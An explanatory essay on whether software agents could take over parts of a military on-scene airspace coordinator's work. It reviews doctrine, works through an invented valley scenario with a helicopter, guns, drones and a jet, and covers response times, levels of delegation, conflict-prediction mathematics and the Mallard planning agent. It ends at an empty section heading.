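# Software agents as on-scene airspace coordinators in military operations

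## What an on-scene airspace coordinator does

Airspace control is the military practice of deciding who may use a volume of air, when and under which rules. The users include fighters, transports, helicopters and drones, as well as missiles and artillery shells, because a shell crosses the same air as the aircraft above the gun. Staffs settle most of this in advance, in written plans and orders. Someone near the scene handles what the staffs cannot foresee, taking competing requests as they come in and finding each user a time, a route or a height. "On-scene airspace coordinator" describes this role but is not a formal military title.

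An on-scene airspace coordinator might hand some of the work to a software agent, a program that observes, decides, and acts or sends messages on someone's behalf without waiting for an instruction at each step. Judging such a handover requires understanding the system around the coordinator, especially where the coordinator's authority comes from.

American doctrine now centres its definition of airspace control on that authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021), quoting the US joint publication JP 3-52, described airspace control as capabilities and procedures that promote the safe, efficient and flexible use of airspace. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, a short doctrine advisory, quotes later wording from the same joint publication, which defines it as "the exercise of delegated authority over designated airspace and users". A program that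 helps to keep aircraft apart is clearly doing airspace control under the older wording, but the newer wording requires the controller to hold authority delegated by a superior. Whether software can hold that authority is as much a legal and moral question as a technical one.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) still circulates online but predates the newer definition. The Air Force has also published a newer edition of its own 2021 text, which Self (2026) presents in *AFDP 3-52 Highlights*. The advisory's header has an unfinished date, "XX Month 2023", but its text quotes a memorandum of 10 July 2025 and lists websites accessed on 21 August 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Releases Timely Doctrine Advisory on Airspace Control for UAS-Dominated Battlefields* (2025) also gives 21 August as the release date. Doctrine advisories are not authoritative, according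 to a disclaimer in a sister document, the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025).

### Who holds the authority

The joint force commander, who commands the forces of all the services in an operation, names an airspace control authority. This single officer has overall responsibility for airspace control in the area. The post normally goes to the commander of the air component, who usually runs air defence as well. The roles are combined because a change of route can affect how air defenders identify an aircraft. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), an aircraft helps to identify itself as friendly by keeping to the published routes and heights.

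One officer cannot direct every aircraft in a theatre, so the airspace control authority divides the area into volumes and assigns each to an airspace control element. An element may be a ground radar unit, an airborne radar aircraft or a cell at an army headquarters that coordinates air support. According to the U.S. Air Force advisory, the authority matches each assignment to what the element can control, and the element must be able to control every user in its volume, including civilians. The authority keeps overall responsibility.

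The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) places this kind of delegation under "distributed control", in which commanders delegate planning, coordination and execution to dispersed locations so that the force keeps the initiative in contested environments. The 2021 U.S. Air Force text states the reason more directly. The Air Force expects adversaries to disrupt communications, so it wants people at every level to be able to make decisions when they cannot reach a superior.

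The airspace control authority cannot approve or forbid another commander's operation. If the two disagree about a piece of airspace, the dispute goes to the joint force commander, who also decides how much risk each kind of airspace user may take. Under NATO doctrine, accepting such risk is a command responsibility. A coordinator at the bottom of this chain therefore arranges missions that others have ordered, within risk limits set by the joint force commander.

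### The plan and the daily order

The authority communicates its decisions to airspace users through two documents. The airspace control plan, which the joint force commander approves, contains the standing rules for an operation. It defines the boundaries of the controlled area, names the authority and the control elements, and states the acceptable risk. It also explains how to identify aircraft, how to request airspace, which of two overlapping requests takes priority, and what to do if radar or radio fails.

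The airspace control order applies those general rules to a specific period, typically 24 hours, and is matched to the day's schedule of air missions (the air tasking order). Pilots and gunners use it to find which zones and routes are active, where they are, when they open and close, and how to enter them. A unit that needs a zone sends a request up to the joint airspace coordination centre, the authority's main office for this work. The centre collects the requests, resolves conflicts between them and issues the order. During a fast-moving ground offensive, it may have to issue changes repeatedly in one day.

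### Positive and procedural control

Two methods keep airspace users apart once they are in the air. Under positive control, a control element continuously identifies and tracks each aircraft electronically and talks to it. Under procedural control, everyone follows orders and rules that the force agreed and published beforehand, so nobody needs a complete view of the airspace.

Positive control gives the best protection against accidents, and commanders normally want it wherever the equipment allows. It is expensive because it requires radars, interrogators that query an aircraft's transponder, data links, radios and constant monitoring by people. Enemy jamming or a cyberattack can disable it. Cruise missiles are fast and hard to track, so NATO doctrine rules out positive control where tracking is unreliable and uses published corridors and timings instead. Heavy traffic can also leave shells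 and drones outside positive control even where manned aircraft are under it.

Procedural control needs far less equipment and is harder to jam, but it wastes airspace. A zone set aside for one user restricts everyone else for as long as it is active, whether or not the user is inside. That is tolerable when there is little traffic, and both NATO and the U.S. Air Force recommend the method for low-density airspace. In practice, forces use positive control where risk or traffic is highest and published procedural measures everywhere else. The published measures are also the backup when the electronics fail, so doctrine requires every positive-control scheme to include a rehearsed way to return to procedural control.

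### Three coordination measures

A coordination measure is a published boundary, route, altitude or zone that keeps users apart. NATO lists several dozen, and three matter most here.

A restricted operations zone (NATO calls it a "restricted operating zone") is a block of airspace in which the authority limits what one or more kinds of user may do. Typical reasons are a refuelling orbit, a parachute drop or battery fire. Other users can pass through only after coordinating with whoever controls the zone.

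A corridor is a route of fixed dimensions. Some corridors let aircraft pass friendly air defences safely. Another type, the slow aviation assets flight route, is for helicopters and other slow aircraft crossing the forward area at low level. NATO doctrine suggests that small drones might use these routes too. France entered a formal reservation about the danger to helicopter formations, insisting that each user must know that others are using the route.

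The coordinating altitude is the height at which responsibility passes from one control element to another. An aircraft may answer to an air force radar unit above that height and to a cell working for the ground commander below it. Anyone who flies or fires through it should coordinate with the elements concerned. The coordination level, in American usage, is the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly. The two terms are easy to confuse. The advisory ends with a question about the coordination level, but the U.S. Air Force release announcing the advisory changed it to a question about the coordinating altitude.

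### Ten minutes in one valley

An invented case shows what the published measures don't cover. An infantry patrol is under fire near the head of a valley three kilometres wide, and one soldier is badly wounded. A casualty-evacuation helicopter has to fly up the valley, land and fly out. An artillery battery has orders to fire in support of the patrol, and its shells will pass over the landing site. Two small drones are already flying, one belonging to the patrol's battalion and the other to a special operations team under a separate commander. A jet, diverted from another task, is about to descend through the coordinating altitude to help the patrol. All of them need the valley's airspace within the same ten minutes, but that morning's airspace control order provides only a helicopter route along the valley floor.

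The regular remedy is to ask the coordination centre to change the order, but nobody could complete and distribute the change in time. For such cases, doctrine lets the airspace control authority allow control elements to arrange changes directly with the affected users before the formal change appears. NATO doctrine also describes "dynamic procedural control", in which an organisation with a good enough picture of events adjusts times and places inside a designated zone. A commander at any level may set this up if the means are available and the airspace control authority is kept informed. The arrangement may cover only coordination, with control staying at the higher level. This is the closest the doctrine comes to describing the on-scene coordinator. It also warns that the method takes a lot of people and communications and may not be sustainable for long.

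The coordinator's task is to find the conflicts, meaning predicted losses of the required separation between two users, and to deconflict them by changing routes, times or heights until none remains. Five users make ten pairs. An illustrative risk table in the NATO doctrine gives distances for eight of them:

| Pair | Minimum separation | When less is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter and shells | 1 km from the trajectory | Immediate fire for troops in contact with the enemy, and the ground commander approves |
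| Jet and shells | 2 km from the trajectory | The same |
| Helicopter or jet, and either drone | 2 km to the side and 1 km in height | Immediate air support for troops in contact, the pilot accepts responsibility for separation, and the ground commander approves |
| Either drone and shells | 1 km, or less for a small drone | The surface commander who owns the drone decides; for another component's drone, its commander must be consulted |

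The table has no row for the helicopter and the jet, or for the two drones. The rows it does have need interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a drone must keep both distances from a helicopter or only one, and whether a casualty evacuation counts as "air support". An experienced controller probably answers such questions from habit, but a programmer would have to get answers from the commander in advance.

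Suppose the aircraft can be separated by height alone. The helicopter stays within about 65 metres of the valley floor. The drones climb to 3,500 feet above the ground, which is the top of the band a U.S. Army handbook gives for small drones and just over a kilometre above the helicopter. The jet stays above roughly 6,800 feet, another kilometre up. These heights keep the aircraft apart, but no choice of heights can separate them from shells that pass over the landing site, so the coordinator has to separate the guns by time. The battery could fire for two minutes while the helicopter waits at the mouth of the valley, or the helicopter could go in first while the guns stay silent. The drones must move aside during the firing unless their owners accept the risk of losing them.

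Both sequences keep everyone apart. The choice between them depends on whether the patrol can do without the guns for longer than the wounded soldier can wait. The coordinator can't determine that by calculating distances, so it needs a commander's priority, either stated beforehand or obtained on the spot. It can then give each user a clearance, which is permission to enter the valley or to fire through it, but it has no authority to cancel the fire mission.

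### Why small drones and loitering munitions strain the system

The two drones are the hardest users of the valley to notice and in some ways the hardest to manage. According to the U.S. Air Force advisory, small drones fly low, often cannot see and avoid other aircraft, and may give off only weak electronic signals. This undermines positive control, which depends on tracking. Procedural control suffers too, because planners typically leave the smaller drones off the daily air tasking order unless their planned heights could cause a conflict. The U.S. Army handbook, which defines small drones as those under 55 pounds, notes that they are concentrated in brigades and smaller units, far below the offices that write the orders. A U.S. Army lessons-learned booklet recommends that division and corps staffs consider the airspace needs of all their users throughout planning, which would help with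 the drones that a staff knows about a day ahead.

A drone that loses its radio link flies a programmed routine, perhaps circling for a while and then heading home. The coordinator also needs to know that routine before the link fails.

One advantage of small drones is that they need little room. The 2021 U.S. Air Force text reports that during the campaign in Iraq and Syria, precise satellite navigation let controllers assign drones to small cells of a reference grid and so fit significantly more users into confined airspace. It adds that these aircraft typically have no other source of navigation. The gain is therefore likely to shrink where an enemy can jam the satellite signal.

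Loitering munitions are even harder to classify. These small flying weapons circle until they have a target, so they behave like a drone for most of the flight and like a shell at the end. One of the six open questions at the end of the advisory is whether such a weapon counts as fires or as an unmanned aircraft. In the valley, a munition that counts as fires must stay 1 km from the helicopter. If it counts as an unmanned aircraft, the 2 km and 1 km distances apply instead, and the pilot must agree before anyone shortens them.

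The remaining questions are how to set the coordination level for drones and loitering munitions, how to define drone sizes, which procedures and technologies the force needs, and who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when manned aircraft, drones, loitering munitions and older kinds of fires conflict. The U.S. Air Force maintains that doctrine for this layer of air already exists, and that the difficulty is managing potentially overwhelming numbers of enemy drones in a crowded space. The numbers are a problem, but if it is still unclear who holds the authority in a four-way conflict, the doctrine has a gap too. The service also has an interest in the matter. In its advisory, it objects to new terms such as "air littoral" for the air just above ground forces, and insists that existing authorities already cover that air.

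### Delegation to a software agent

In doctrine, delegation means that a commander passes authority to a subordinate but keeps overall responsibility. Delegation to software can take several forms, which differ in how much the human still does. The agent may only advise, for instance by showing the coordinator the two firing sequences and the waiting time for each. It may act unless vetoed, for instance by announcing that it will send both drones to 3,500 feet in fifteen seconds and doing so if nobody objects. Or it may act alone within set limits, free to move the drones but never to release the guns or turn back the helicopter. One agent can work at different degrees of delegation for different users at once.

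Commanders already attach conditions when they delegate to people, and a program should meet at least the same ones. The joint force commander should approve the delegation, and the airspace control plan should state its terms. The airspace control authority must stay informed. The element in charge must be able to control every user in its volume of airspace. Software in the valley would find this last condition hard to meet, because an agent with no link to the special operations team's drone would fail it even if it planned well for the other four users.

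## Which of the coordinator's functions could be handed to software

A commander is unlikely to hand the coordinator's whole job to software. A program that tracks five airspace users well may have no basis for deciding whether a wounded soldier can wait two minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Control of Aircraft and Missiles* (1998) assigns judgement to Marines and the retrieval and processing of information to automated systems. That rule works for tasks that require only one or the other, but much of a coordinator's work requires both.

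For delegation, the coordinator's job divides into eight functions. The times are rough estimates for low-level traffic in a place like the valley.

| Function | Time available | Can anyone undo an error? | What the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the air picture (who is where) | Seconds, continuously | Yes, at the next position report, if someone notices | Calculation, with some judgement when an identity is in doubt |
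| Predict conflicts | Seconds | A false alarm, yes; a missed conflict, only while there is room to turn | Calculation |
| Propose a solution | Seconds to a minute | Yes, because nothing has moved yet | Calculation, plus local facts such as weather |
| Set priorities | Hours in planning, a minute or two for a surprise | Until someone acts on them | Judgement about whose mission matters more |
| Grant or refuse a clearance | Half a minute to several minutes | A grant, until the user enters; a refusal, yes, but the lost time is gone | Calculation where a stated priority settles the matter, otherwise judgement |
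| Pass instructions | Seconds | Yes, if the pilot's readback (repeating the instruction aloud) exposes it in time | Accuracy only |
| Clear airspace for fires | Seconds to a few minutes | Only until the gun fires | Calculation of the danger area, and judgement about the risk to others |
| Hand over to another controller | A minute or more, since the route shows it coming | Yes, while either controller can still reach the user | Calculation of the crossing time, and the other controller's agreement |

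Granting a clearance is the hardest of these functions to classify. According to the U.S. Army's 2013 field manual on airspace control, the airspace control authority approves, amends or disapproves requests in line with the joint force commander's guidance. A human who grants clearances is therefore partly applying the commander's judgement, and a program could do the same where the guidance is exact enough. It could apply "urgent casualties go before resupply drones", but not "support the main effort", because two users can both claim to be doing that.

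Clearing airspace for fires is the coordinator's most consequential function, because a shell cannot be recalled once fired. The coordinator does not order the battery to fire, but declaring the airspace clear removes the last restriction on firing.

### The time budget

Two jets that close at 500 metres per second from 37 kilometres apart meet after 74 seconds. A helicopter and a drone that close at 90 metres per second from 3 kilometres apart meet after 33 seconds. The coordinator has less time than this to prevent a conflict, because a conflict is a loss of separation, which happens well before a collision. If the 2 kilometres in NATO's illustrative risk table applies to the helicopter and the drone, they lose separation after closing 1 kilometre, which takes 11 seconds. The jets would break the five-nautical-mile minimum common in civil radar control after about 55 seconds.

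The most useful measurement of how controllers respond to software's suggestions comes from a civilian study, *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992). It tested a program that displayed one suggested manoeuvre when the radar system predicted that two aircraft would come too close. Eight fully qualified controllers worked about 68 hours of simulated traffic, at loads from moderately high to very high. They took 17.7 seconds on average to notice a suggestion, read it and begin to say that it was acceptable. Responses ranged from 3 to 71 seconds.

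Cardosi and colleagues then combined these times with earlier recordings of radio exchanges. They concluded that designers should allow up to 49 seconds from when a suggestion appears to when the pilot first moves the controls. An earlier simulation, with a prototype and a slightly lighter workload, had given a mean of 13 seconds and a limit of 40.

Both limits rest on the assumption that pilots start to manoeuvre almost as soon as they acknowledge the instruction, which later work suggests is optimistic. Lutz, Chatterji and Idris (2022), in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, matched radio recordings with the tracks of civil flights. A turn became visible on the track about 17 seconds after the controller stopped speaking, and the aircraft completed it after about 69 seconds. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, in *A Methodology for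 Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, cite a larger analysis of roughly 830,000 clearances, in which pilots took 20 to 21 seconds to begin, though some took much longer.

Speaking the instruction also takes time. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix counted about 13 messages and 76 seconds of airtime for each civil aircraft that a controller handled, or roughly 6 seconds a message. The whole sequence then takes 41 seconds: 18 to accept a suggestion, 6 to speak and 17 for the turn to show. This is a crude estimate because it adds averages from separate studies. An agent that immediately issued its own solution by voice would eliminate the 18 seconds for acceptance, reducing the total to 23.

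| Event, in seconds from the start | Two jets | Helicopter and drone |
|---|---|---|
| They lose the required separation | 55 | 11 |
| They meet | 74 | 33 |
| A turn shows, if a human accepts a suggestion | 41 | 41 |
| A turn shows, if software issues the instruction by voice | 23 | 23 |

A human with no other tasks can, on average, just manage to keep the jets apart. With the helicopter and the drone, the human's instruction would take effect eight seconds after the two had collided. Software would start the turn in time to avoid a collision, but 12 seconds too late to maintain the required separation. Sending the order directly to the drone over a data link would be faster still, but the helicopter is probably faster than the drone and would keep closing on it.

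The remedy for the slow pair is therefore to start earlier. A human coordinator would have to receive the suggestion when the helicopter and the drone were at least 5.7 kilometres apart for a turn to begin before they were 2 kilometres apart. An agent working by voice would need about 4.1 kilometres. The shorter distance is an advantage in a winding valley where radar can detect aircraft only at short range, but better sensors could provide the same margin without delegation.

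These totals could be too high or too low. Military crews who expect trouble may turn faster than airline pilots on a routine flight, but the controllers in the simulation had a computer to find the conflict for them. Krauth and colleagues point out that operational recordings do not show when a controller notices a conflict, so how long a person takes to spot one unaided is largely unknown.

### Three degrees of delegation

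The three degrees of delegation differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the agent only *advises*, it takes no action. If it *acts unless vetoed*, it treats silence as consent and proceeds. If it *acts alone within set limits*, it has already acted, and it must report what it did and ask the human about anything outside those limits.

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different level. This distinction matters more here, because an agent in the valley might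 do all of the tracking without choosing any of the actions.

The three degrees group the ten levels of the older scale. Advising covers the first five, up to and including the level where the computer carries out its suggestion once a human approves. The veto is the sixth level. The top four differ mainly in whether the computer tells the human what it has done. Airspace control can use only the lowest of these four, because the airspace control authority must stay informed.

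Replying to the engineer David Kaber's defence of the scales, Jamieson and Skraaning called their predictive value questionable and doubted that they help anyone design or run a highly automated system. The criticism is fair if someone expects the label "acts unless vetoed" to predict how well a person and a program will perform together. It has less force if a commander uses the labels as terms of a delegation, which only need to specify who decides and what silence means. The commander still has to test whether the arrangement works.

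### Placing the eight functions

*Keeping the air picture, predicting conflicts and passing instructions* can go to an agent that acts alone. All three need a response within seconds and involve little or no judgement about missions. They also recur constantly, so a human who had to approve every track update would have no time for other work. If the agent loses contact with a drone, it should mark the drone as lost and never delete its last position from the display. It should refer a doubtful identity to a person, because air defenders may act on the answer. It should pass only instructions that someone with the authority has approved, or that fall within its own delegation.

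*Proposing a solution* is advice, and the simulation by Cardosi and colleagues shows why a proposal should not automatically become an order. Their program did not account for restricted airspace or thunderstorms, so a controller had to check that each suggested turn did not lead into one. It proposed a manoeuvre for only 43 percent of its 1,411 conflict alerts and could offer no resolution for 53 percent. The controllers considered it unreliable and said they would be reluctant to use it with real traffic. Programs have improved a great deal since 1992, but a better algorithm can still propose a turn into a parachute drop if nobody has entered the drop into the system.

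An agent should also only advise on *setting priorities* and *clearing airspace for fires*. It can tell the commander that letting the helicopter in first would silence the guns for four minutes, but it cannot determine from that figure whether four minutes is too long. For fires, the agent can calculate which users the shells would endanger and show whether they have moved. A person should then declare the airspace clear, because this is the one function in which a wrong answer can kill someone with no later chance to correct it. Whether the law would permit an agent to make that declaration is a separate question.

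*Granting or refusing a clearance* and *handing over to another controller* suit an agent that acts unless vetoed, because both usually leave time for an objection and mostly follow rules. A handover has a further safeguard, since the receiving controller must accept the aircraft. However, an agent should not refuse an urgent casualty evacuation without the coordinator's approval, even with a veto period, because a busy coordinator may miss the notice.

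A veto is useful only if the coordinator has time to use it. If an agent announced that it would send both drones to 3,500 feet in fifteen seconds, the drones would often be climbing before the coordinator had judged the plan. Controllers in the 1992 simulation needed 17.7 seconds on average just to read and judge a suggestion, and Krauth and colleagues put the 95th percentile for such responses at nearly 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is therefore a sensible minimum for a veto period, assuming the coordinator is watching the screen.

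That minimum leaves a gap because the helicopter and the drone lose their separation in 11 seconds. A 30-second veto period is too long to protect them, and so is the roughly 18 seconds a person needs to accept advice. The commander can either let the agent move drones without asking in the last half minute, or accept that nobody will move them in time. Moving a drone is the easiest of these actions to justify because a drone carries no crew and can usually resume its task. But the drone may be the patrol's only view of the enemy, so its owner should agree to the arrangement beforehand.

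### The argument for delegation

The Department of the Air Force AI Accelerator's *Multi-Agent Teaming and Coordination for Congested Aerospace Environment* states the purpose of a research programme and lists the usual reasons for wanting more automation: growing congestion, time delays, limits on communication, and teams that mix humans with autonomous machines. Its examples include drone swarms for search and rescue. It treats the trade-offs between decentralisation, robustness and efficiency as open research questions and offers no measurements.

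The argument, applied to the on-scene coordinator, is that there will be more airspace users than people can handle, voice radio is too slow to direct them, and an enemy will cut the links to the headquarters that could otherwise coordinate them. The conclusion is that something on the scene must make the decisions, and that only software is fast enough.

Five airspace users make ten pairs that might conflict, but fifty make 1,225, which is more than any human can watch. Where simple procedures suffice, no one has to watch them all. Dividing the fifty users evenly among five separate height bands leaves only 225 pairs that share a band, and smaller zones within each band would cut the number again. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control System* (2019) describes a continuum from uncontrolled airspace through standing procedures to full positive control, with each step lowering the risk and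 raising the cost.

Height bands do not help in the valley while the guns are firing, because shells pass through all of them. They also fail when a mission requires users to share the same airspace, as when a helicopter has to land where a drone is watching. The number of conflicts that remain after competent planning is therefore a better measure of the need for an agent than the number of users, and it may be small in much of a theatre.

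The figures from Prinzo and colleagues imply that five users would take up more than six of the valley's ten minutes on a single voice frequency. Eight would not fit even if nobody paused. Those figures are civil, and military crews may say less, but one frequency can clearly serve only a limited number of users.

The claim that usually accompanies this one, that voice is unreliable, is weaker. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight American control centres and found that pilots read back fewer than 1 percent of 3,576 clearances wrongly. Controllers missed only three of the 27 errors. However, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4 percent of the total and 26 percent of the errors. The coordinator's instruction to the helicopter would be that long: hold here, enter at this time, follow this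 route, stay below this height, and call this unit on leaving.

A data link removes the wait for a turn on the radio, and an agent can fill in the message faster than a person can type it, but most of the pilot's delay remains. Remote pilots add a little more delay. Hayashi (2022) estimated the one-way voice delay to an unmanned aircraft at 0.4 seconds over a ground link and 0.9 seconds over a satellite link. The most time is saved when the agent sends its message directly to a drone's software.

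Commanders may use any capacity this frees to send more traffic. A commander who sees five users pass safely through the valley has every reason to send ten next time. The result is more missions, which may be what the commander wanted, but no wider margin of safety. The margin may even be narrower, because if the agent fails with ten users in the valley, a person with a radio would have to take over more traffic than one frequency can carry. The force could prevent this by capping traffic at what the backup procedures can handle, but it would then give up part of the gain for which it bought the software.

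Cut links are the strongest reason to make decisions on the scene but the weakest reason to have software make them. The U.S. Marine Corps has long relied on people for this, and under its doctrine the aviation commander shares his intent in advance so that controllers and aircrews can make time-critical decisions themselves. An agent on the scene with no link to the rear is in the same position as a lieutenant there. Both can apply the commander's answer if he has already said who goes first, but the software has no more right than the lieutenant to invent one if he has not. Jamming may also affect the local radios and data links that an agent needs to coordinate aircraft, and the Marine Corps warns that its control of aircraft degrades severely without free use of the radio spectrum.

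Getting permission can be the bottleneck even when every link works. Under the Army field manual, a commander whose theatre-wide mission would harm operations in a ground commander's area must change the plan, solve the problem, or consult the joint force commander. No algorithm can shorten that conversation, and trials of how fast software calculates routes don't measure how long it takes.

A force could find the source of its delays by timing a few hundred real requests and recording how much of each went to noticing, calculating, asking permission and transmitting. If calculation and transmission take up most of the time, an agent would help. If most of the time is spent waiting for a commander's answer, priorities written in advance would save more time and cost less than an agent, which would need those same priorities before it could grant any contested clearance.

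## How a software agent predicts a conflict and plans around it

Predicting conflicts and planning around them is easiest to understand when a single agent receives every airspace user's position and velocity and has no other agent to negotiate with.

### The closest approach

The agent checks the users two at a time. For each pair it takes the relative position r (where one user is, measured from the other) and the relative velocity v (how fast and in which direction that position is changing). If both users fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them after t seconds is |r + vt|. The square of this distance is r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v), where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Setting the slope of that curve to zero gives the time of closest approach:

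t∗ = −(r·v) / (v·v)

The miss distance, meaning the distance at that moment, is |r + v t∗|.

Suppose a drone in the valley is 3,000 metres ahead of the helicopter and 400 metres to one side, and the gap ahead shrinks by 90 metres every second. The drone's relative position is r = (3000, 400) m and its relative velocity is v = (−90, 0) m/s, so the closest approach comes after −(r·v)/(v·v) = 270,000/8,100, or about 33 seconds. The two aircraft will then be 400 metres apart, which is a conflict if the commander requires 500.

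The two aircraft come within 500 metres of each other slightly earlier, after 30 seconds.

A negative t∗ means that the two users are already moving apart. If they fly in formation, v is zero and the formula fails, so the program must compare their present distance with the minimum instead. It must also check height separately. Where either horizontal or vertical separation is enough, as in civil radar control, two users are in conflict only if they are too close horizontally and in height at the same time.

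Forty users make 780 pairs, and a laptop can apply the formula to all of them in well under a millisecond. An agent's predictions are limited far more by the quality of r and v, and by the assumption that everyone will keep flying straight, than by the arithmetic.

### Position error and uncertain intent

Suppose the helicopter's reported position may be wrong by 50 metres and the drone's by 100, and wind may push the two together sideways at 5 metres per second. Over 33 seconds, the drift could reach 167 metres. To be certain of 500 metres of separation, the agent would have to require a predicted miss distance of 817 metres (500 + 50 + 100 + 167). For an encounter two minutes away, it would have to require 1,250 metres.

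These are worst cases. Errors rarely all point the same way, so a designer may accept a small chance of a breach to get a smaller margin. The margin still grows with time, and a large margin produces false alarms. If the agent wrongly flagged 1 percent of 780 pairs, the coordinator would see about eight false conflicts at every check.

Even well-equipped civil systems make imperfect predictions. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, a simulation that uses real flight data to reproduce the traffic in a real piece of airspace. It is part of Project Bluebird, a research programme run by the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which controls much of Britain's airspace. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its predictions of descent rate were wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009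 for a standard industry model. Over two minutes, an error of that size would put the predicted altitude off by more than the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation between aircraft.

The twin receives aircraft positions about every six seconds. Between reports, the helicopter and the drone would get 540 metres closer to each other, which is more than the separation they are supposed to keep.

Uncertain intent is usually a bigger problem than uncertain position. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that may turn at any moment could be anywhere within a kilometre of its present position after 33 seconds. If it starts in the middle of the valley, it could reach either side within 50 seconds. An agent that knows the drone's route can protect a narrow tube around it. Without the route, it has to protect everywhere the drone might go, which soon closes the valley to other aircraft. Getting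 drone operators to share even a rough route may therefore help more than buying a better radar.

### Planning in space and time

A firing zone is an obstacle with a start time and an end time. Suppose the battery will open fire in 180 seconds and keep firing for 120 seconds, and each shell spends 40 seconds in the air. The last shell leaves the gun at 300 seconds and lands at 340 seconds, so the agent must keep the zone closed for 40 seconds after the guns stop.

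The helicopter is at the mouth of the valley, 4 kilometres from the landing site, and flies at 60 metres per second. It needs 67 seconds to get there, perhaps 60 to load the casualty and another 17 to get a kilometre clear of the shells' path. If it leaves at once, it is clear at 144 seconds, with 36 to spare. If loading takes 100 seconds, that margin disappears, so the agent must check the arrival, loading and departure together.

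If the helicopter waits, it can leave the valley mouth at 290 seconds, while the battery is still firing, and reach the edge of the danger area as the last shell lands. A planner that held it at the valley mouth until the zone opened at 340 seconds would delay the wounded soldier's care by 50 seconds. A prudent planner would still keep some of that delay as a margin for a late round.

A program finds such plans by treating time as an extra dimension. It divides the valley into cells and searches through combinations of cell and time. At each step, an airspace user can move to a neighbouring cell or wait, but only if the airspace is free for as long as the step lasts. With one-second steps, a thousand cells over ten minutes make 600,000 combinations. The program can reduce that number by storing only the intervals in which each cell is free, a method that roboticists call safe-interval path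 planning. The landing site then needs two entries, before 180 seconds and after 340. A helicopter can wait by hovering, but a jet has to circle and needs free airspace to do so.

This method works for one user when everyone else's plan is fixed. Planning gets much harder when the agent may change several plans, because fixing a conflict between one pair can create a conflict in another. In the valley, the agent could move the drone 200 metres further from the helicopter's path, so that they pass 600 metres apart. If the special operations drone was 600 metres beyond the first one, the two drones are now only 400 metres apart. The second drone would move towards the jet if it climbed and towards the helicopter if it descended. Moving the helicopter 100 metres away from the first drone would have solved the original problem without disturbing anyone else.

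An agent could avoid this trap by comparing every combination of plans, but the number of combinations grows too quickly with the number of airspace users. If each user has ten options, five users have 100,000 combinations and forty have 10 to the power of 40. Practical planners therefore examine only a small fraction of the combinations, and much of their design is about choosing which ones. ASTARTE, an American defence research programme, aimed to do this kind of planning in real time for mixed military traffic.

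### How the Mallard agent works

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design in unusual detail. Its agent, Mallard, is part of Project Bluebird and manages airliners at cruising heights. Mallard repeats the same cycle every few seconds.

Mallard begins with the position, velocity and flight plan of every aircraft in its sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan available, ignoring other traffic. It then simulates all these plans together in the digital twin, up to an hour ahead. Some runs vary the wind or make the pilots slow to respond. Others assume that the radio fails and every aircraft keeps following its last instruction for 15 minutes. Mallard therefore treats a plan as unsafe if it keeps aircraft apart only while the controller can still talk to them.

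If the simulation shows conflicts, Mallard handles the earliest first, because fixing it may remove later ones. It classifies the encounter by the two aircraft's vertical motion, the angle between their paths and which is faster. There are 36 combinations, each with a ranked list of remedies that the designers worked out with controllers. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height, the preferred remedy is to move both sideways. Alternatives include a descent, a climb, and having one aircraft trail the other at the same speed.

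Each plan is a chain of instructions, and each instruction has a condition that starts it and another that ends it. After predicting a conflict, Mallard finds the instruction that caused it, which is the one in force at the time, for example "stay on the centre of the route", and replaces only that instruction. Conditions usually refer to events, such as two aircraft having passed each other, so the plan still makes sense if the wind delays them.

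Predefined lanes keep the number of choices small. A controller who steers aircraft in five-degree steps has 72 headings to choose from, whereas Mallard has three lanes, one along the centre of the route and one 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The outer lanes are 7 miles apart and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, so two aircraft, one in each outer lane, stay at least 5 miles apart even if the radio fails.

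After each replacement, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains or a new one has appeared, it adds another fix on top of the last. If three fixes in a row don't produce a safe plan, it backtracks, undoing the latest fix and trying the next one on the list, then going back further as the options run out. In the valley example, backtracking would eventually lead the agent to try moving the helicopter after its bad choice about the drone reached a dead end. To keep from going in circles, once Mallard has moved an aircraft right to avoid another, it may not move that aircraft left until the danger has passed.

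Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes, even if a better one exists. If no plan passes, it sends both aircraft to vacant heights and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count that outcome as a failure in their tests.

Each fix deals with one conflict, and a plan can contain at most three fixes, so the published procedure cannot resolve four unrelated conflicts within the same hour, even if each is easy to fix. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and note that it can be raised, but each additional fix multiplies the number of possible plans. With the five named remedies, a limit of three fixes allows up to 155 alternatives, and a limit of four allows up to 780.

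Simulating the alternatives could be slow. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real time, so an hour of traffic takes 72 seconds, and 155 such runs would take about three hours. Mallard's rules should discard most of the alternatives early, and a simpler simulation could run far faster. But Kent and colleagues published no timings to support the claim that the cycle repeats every few seconds.

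### How the Bluebird agents have performed

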